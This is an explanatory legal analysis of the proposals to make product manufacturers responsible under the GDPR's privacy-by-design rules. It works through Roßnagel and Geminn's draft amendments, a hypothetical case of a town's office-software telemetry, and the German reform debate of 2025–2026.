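Article 25 makes controllers alone responsible for the design of their systems, although they can configure only what their suppliers allow. Roßnagel and Geminn argue in their 2020 book that this flaw by itself will keep the article from bringing privacy-friendly technology into wide use. A product's designer ultimately decides how much data it collects, and Article 25 gives consumers no right to demand a better design.

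The GDPR addresses manufacturers only in recital 78, which does not bind them. Under the recital, producers "should be encouraged" to consider data protection when they develop products and to make sure that controllers and processors can meet their duties.

### Why controllers depend on their suppliers

Roßnagel and Geminn quote a 2019 report by the supervisory authority of Schleswig-Holstein. The authority found that even organisations that wanted to comply were unhappy, because manufacturers and service providers often gave them no help.

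The data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg (LfDI) uses operating systems as an example in an evaluation of the GDPR, *Evalierungsbericht Stand 17.12.2019* (2019). Only a few operating systems exist, and they usually come pre-installed. The company that buys the computers must find and fix any weaknesses, bad settings and unwanted functions, while the manufacturer has no duty to deliver a product without them. Every buyer therefore has to make the same fixes, and the work falls disproportionately on small firms.

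The commissioner's other example is a door lock that opens with a phone app and exchanges data with its maker, possibly outside the EU. A company that installs the lock is responsible for data processing it cannot inspect. If a private household installs it, the commissioner finds no controller, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity. That conclusion goes too far, because a maker that uses the lock's data for its own purposes is itself a controller, and the household exemption does not protect it. The household case lacks a controller only when the maker does not use the data this way.

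For social networks, whose operators build or control their own systems, Roßnagel and Geminn think it hardly matters whether the law addresses manufacturers or controllers.

### The duties drafted by the German authorities

The German Data Protection Conference (DSK), the joint body of Germany's federal and state supervisory authorities, drafted the core of the scheme for a 2019 report on its experience with the GDPR. Roßnagel and Geminn adopt the DSK's text in proposals 25 and 32 of the 2024 policy paper.

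A new Article 4(27) would define the manufacturer as the "producer" in Article 3 of the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes producers liable for harm from defective products. This covers makers of finished products and components, companies that sell a product under their own brand, and importers. Courts could draw on existing product liability cases to decide who counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer that determines the purposes and means of processing would remain a controller.

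A new Article 24(4) would give manufacturers two duties:

- They would have to design products, services and applications so that controllers and processors can meet their data protection obligations "without having to make unreasonable changes". Roßnagel and Geminn read this as covering every obligation, including security, data subjects' rights and both duties in Article 25.
- On request, they would have to supply the information a controller needs for its records of processing, for reporting a data breach to the authority and for informing the people affected.

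The design duty takes account of the state of the art but does not mention cost, so it is stricter than Article 25(1), which has a long list of qualifications.

Proposal 32 adds remedies against manufacturers. An amended Article 79 would let data subjects take a manufacturer to court. Roßnagel and Geminn expect them to approach the controller first and to sue the manufacturer if the controller is technically unable to help. A new Article 82(7) would make the manufacturer liable for damage its acts or omissions helped cause. The manufacturer would owe compensation to data subjects, alongside the controller or processor, and to the controller and processor themselves.

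### What Roßnagel and Geminn added

The Conference's draft gives supervisory authorities no powers over manufacturers and does not provide for fines. Roßnagel and Geminn add both and describe this as completing the Conference's intention. That description is generous, because the Conference had said in its report that it would leave enforcement to consumer protection law and possibly competition law.

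Proposal 30 would let authorities demand information from manufacturers, notify them of alleged infringements, warn them, reprimand them and order them to comply. Proposal 33 would extend the fines in Article 83(4) to breaches of the new Article 24(4) and of Article 25. Manufacturers would face the same maximum fines as controllers, including the higher maximum for disobeying an order.

Before Roßnagel and Geminn, the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg (LfDI) had explicitly gone beyond the Conference's position in December 2019, arguing that manufacturers' duties were unenforceable unless authorities could inspect manufacturers, importers and suppliers. The commissioner also asked for sanctions. Roßnagel and Geminn acknowledge the demand for powers in their book, and their own contribution is the detailed wording.

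In proposal 26, they also propose adding manufacturers to Article 25(1). They see this partly as a clarification and partly as a fallback in case legislators reject Article 24(4). The fallback is weaker because manufacturers could invoke cost and the other vague qualifications of the design duty.

### A town buys office software

Suppose a German town installs office software on its own computers. Several times a day, the program produces telemetry, or automatic reports on how people use it. The reports show which functions each clerk used and when, and sometimes the name of a document that crashed the program. If a file name combines "eviction" with a surname, it also reveals something about a resident. The town finds no setting that turns the telemetry off.

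Under present law the town is a controller, because it chose the software for its own work. The supervisory authority can order it to block the reports or stop using the program. Clerks and residents can sue it and claim compensation for any damage. A fine is unlikely, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether authorities may fine public bodies, and German law generally rules this out. Italy allows such fines, so Rome could be fined over its parking meters.

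Whether the GDPR binds the software's maker depends on where the reports go. If the maker receives them and uses them to improve its product, it decides on that purpose and is a controller too. In its 2019 *Fashion ID* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held a website operator jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and transmitting visitors' data through an embedded "Like" button. By analogy, the town and the maker would probably share responsibility for collecting and sending the telemetry. But if the program only writes its log to the town's server, the maker never handles the data and has no duties under the GDPR.

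| Action against the maker | Present law, if it uses the reports | Present law, if the log stays with the town | Draft, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the authority | Yes, as a controller | No | Yes, for the design of the product |
| Lawsuit by a clerk or resident | Yes | No basis in the GDPR | Yes |
| Claim by the town for compensation it has paid | Yes, for the maker's share of the responsibility | Only under the purchase contract | Yes |
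| Fine | Yes, as a controller | No | Yes, as a manufacturer |

The draft would therefore have the greatest effect where the log stays with the town. At present nobody would pay a fine for that log, and the authority could issue an order only to the town, which cannot change the program.

The maker could still argue in its defence that the town does not need to make "unreasonable changes" to the product, because it can delete the log every night with a simple script or block outgoing reports with a firewall. A large city's IT department might manage either, but a village with one part-time administrator might not, and the draft does not specify whose abilities count.

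### Gaps in the draft

Proposal 27, which contains the new default rule, still names only the controller in Article 25(2). Article 24(4) would oblige the manufacturer to provide an off switch, since the town could not otherwise set a lawful default, but would not clearly require the software to be delivered with the telemetry off. Many small organisations never change the settings they receive, so this omission undermines one of the main reasons for binding manufacturers. Adding the words "and the manufacturer" to Article 25(2) would correct it.

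The amended Article 25(1) would require manufacturers to take measures when somebody determines the means of processing and again "at the time of the processing itself". This timing is a problem because a company that sold a town a program three years ago takes no part in the town's processing today. A court might read the phrase as a duty to supply updates, but the draft does not say how long that duty would last. It would be clearer to require measures during development and for as long as the manufacturer supports the product.

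The power to issue orders has a similar defect. Under the amended Article 58(2)(d), an authority could order a manufacturer to bring "processing operations" into compliance, but the maker of a program that logs only to the town's server has no processing operations. The Conference noted in 2019 that this phrase does not suit duties that are independent of any particular processing, such as appointing a data protection officer. It proposed letting authorities also give orders about measures and the fulfilment of duties. Roßnagel and Geminn could have adopted that wording along with the rest.

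They also consider the five powers sufficient when combined with fines and lawsuits, although the powers do not include audits or access to a manufacturer's premises. An authority can install office software and watch what it sends, but it would have to rely on the manufacturer's answers to learn why the software was built that way or whether a less intrusive version exists.

The definition of manufacturer also needs updating. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, repeals the 1985 directive with effect from 9 December 2026, although the old one continues to govern products placed on the market before that date. References to the old directive count as references to the new one, so the definition would still work. The change helps Roßnagel and Geminn in one respect, because the new directive expressly includes software. Lawyers had long disputed whether software was a "product"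 under the 1985 text.

The change also raises new questions. The 2024 directive treats importers as a separate group, so legislators would have to decide again whether importers of software should have a manufacturer's duties. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but that exemption is part of the directive's scope, and the draft borrows only the definition of a producer. A volunteer who publishes a free calendar program might therefore have to answer requests from companies that use it.

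Consumers who use a product at home could gain less than the commissioner's door lock example suggests. The test in Article 24(4) is whether controllers and processors can meet their duties with the product, and private households usually have no such duties. Roßnagel and Geminn's proposal 1 would partly solve this by applying selected GDPR rules to risky processing in private life.

### Whether buyers and existing law already reach manufacturers

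Some EU institutions expected buyers to put pressure on manufacturers. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, argued in 2012 that imposing the obligation on controllers would create incentives for the market, since controllers would need products that allowed them to comply. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines similarly advise controllers against choosing suppliers whose systems do not support compliance. Under Recital 78, public tenders should also take data protection by design and by default into account, which is directly relevant to a town.

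A large buyer can get a manufacturer to change its product. In 2018 a privacy assessment for the Dutch government found that Microsoft Office sent Microsoft extensive telemetry over which users had little control. The government negotiated on behalf of about 300,000 workplaces, and in 2019 Microsoft gave its customers more control over the data. A single town has no comparable bargaining power, particularly if its staff need to exchange files with other offices that use the same program. The Dutch case also supports one of the authorities' arguments, because one change by the manufacturer helped customers who had never negotiated.

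Another objection is that the GDPR already reaches many manufacturers in other roles. A company that uses telemetry for its own purposes is a controller, and one that hosts a customer's documents is a processor. Article 28 allows controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. Authorities can give orders to both controllers and processors and fine them. As more software moves from the customer's computer to the maker's servers, fewer manufacturers remain outside the GDPR's scope.

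Roßnagel and Geminn's case is therefore narrower than their general description of unregulated manufacturers implies. It is strongest for software that customers run themselves and for components inside other products. It also holds for some hosted services, because Article 25 places no direct duty on processors. The town must find a processor with sufficient guarantees. If every suitable provider offers the same poor settings, the town has a reason under Article 28 to refuse them all, but no way to get a better one.

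### The reform debate of 2025 and 2026

Roßnagel and Geminn cite similar demands made in Germany in 2019 by the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments take part in federal legislation, and by the federal government's Data Ethics Commission. But the European Commission's evaluation of the GDPR, published in June 2020, did not discuss any proposals for amending the text. Roßnagel and Geminn called this omission harmful to the future of data protection law.

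The Commission reopened the subject in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. The package did not include duties for manufacturers. In the DSK's press release *Datenschutzkonferenz macht Reformvorschläge für die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (2025), its chair, Meike Kamp, complained that the Commission was passing over simple changes, such as duties for manufacturers, that would relieve small and medium-sized companies.

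Germany's chancellor and the heads of the state governments had just taken up the same idea in a modernisation agenda agreed on 4 December 2025. According to the law firm Covington, the agenda would shift some responsibilities from users to the manufacturers and providers of standard IT products, so that organisations could use those products lawfully with less effort. It would also repeal Germany's national rules on when an organisation must appoint a data protection officer, a plan the Conference opposes. The government thus supports binding manufacturers as part of a programme to reduce the burden on users, but its support does not extend to Roßnagel's wider aim of data avoidance.

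Eight days later the Conference (DSK) backed the agenda's goal in its resolution *DSGVO-Reform* (2025) and renewed its 2019 proposals essentially unchanged. Manufacturers would issue declarations of conformity, which controllers could use to show their own compliance. The Conference also wants to extend the duty of privacy-friendly defaults to processors, which Roßnagel and Geminn's draft does not propose.

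The resolution names two EU laws as models. The AI Act places many duties on the companies that develop AI systems. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on hardware and software security, requires manufacturers to build secure products and to limit the data those products process. Its main duties apply from December 2027. The Conference concludes that its proposal would not add a considerable burden, because manufacturers will have most of these duties anyway.

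That is doubtful. The Cyber Resilience Act limits data to what a product's intended purpose requires, and the manufacturer defines that purpose. The maker of the town's software could include "continuous improvement through usage analysis" in that purpose. Roßnagel and Geminn criticise Article 25(2) for giving controllers the same freedom to define the purpose.

The Conference asked for more in March 2026, in its submission to the Commission's Digital Fitness Check, a review of how the EU's digital laws work together. The DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Digital Fitness Check* (2026) proposes that all the principles in Article 5(1), not just security and data minimisation, should apply to manufacturers and providers. It also proposes that manufacturers supply largely standardised information for records of processing and for data protection impact assessments, the written risk analyses that controllers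 must prepare before high-risk processing. The town would only have to adapt these documents to its own use. This would relieve the town considerably but create substantial new work for the maker, which cannot know every purpose for which customers will use a word processor.

Neither the resolution nor the submission includes the powers and fines against manufacturers that Roßnagel and Geminn drafted. Without them, the authority in the town's case could still address only the town if the log stayed on the town's server.

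Germany's state data protection authorities (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder) repeated the demand on 18 June 2026 in their *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes*. They call for manufacturers to be responsible for their products under the GDPR, on the model of the AI Act, but give the demand only one sentence in a paper mostly about how supervision is organised. In mid-2026 it remained a German demand for a change that only the EU's legislators can make.

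### Roßnagel's part in the debate and Microsoft 365

The state authorities adopted the June paper unanimously, so Roßnagel's office in Hesse supported it. His own contributions in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern a different dispute over whether Germany should centralise data protection supervision. His office's website carries *10 Vorschläge zur Modernisierung der Datenschutzaufsicht*, ten proposals for closer cooperation between the authorities, none of which deals with manufacturers. His recent writings listed there, including a 2025 newspaper article with Kamp and the Hamburg commissioner Thomas Fuchs, are also about supervision. The 2024 policy paper is still the best source for his detailed views on manufacturers.

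In November 2022 the Conference found that organisations could not rely on Microsoft's standard data processing contract to show that they were using Microsoft 365, its online office package, lawfully. Roßnagel's office held talks with Microsoft in 2025 and announced that November that organisations in Hesse could use the package lawfully if they took certain steps themselves.

Microsoft hosts the service and so has a processor's duties, which gave the talks a legal footing that they would not have had with the maker of purely local software. This limits how far critics of a new manufacturer duty can cite the case as proof that authorities can already obtain changes from a powerful supplier. It also took three years to get from the Conference's finding to the announcement, and a regulator had to negotiate the changes. The customers, whom the GDPR makes responsible for choosing a lawful product,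 had not obtained them on their own.
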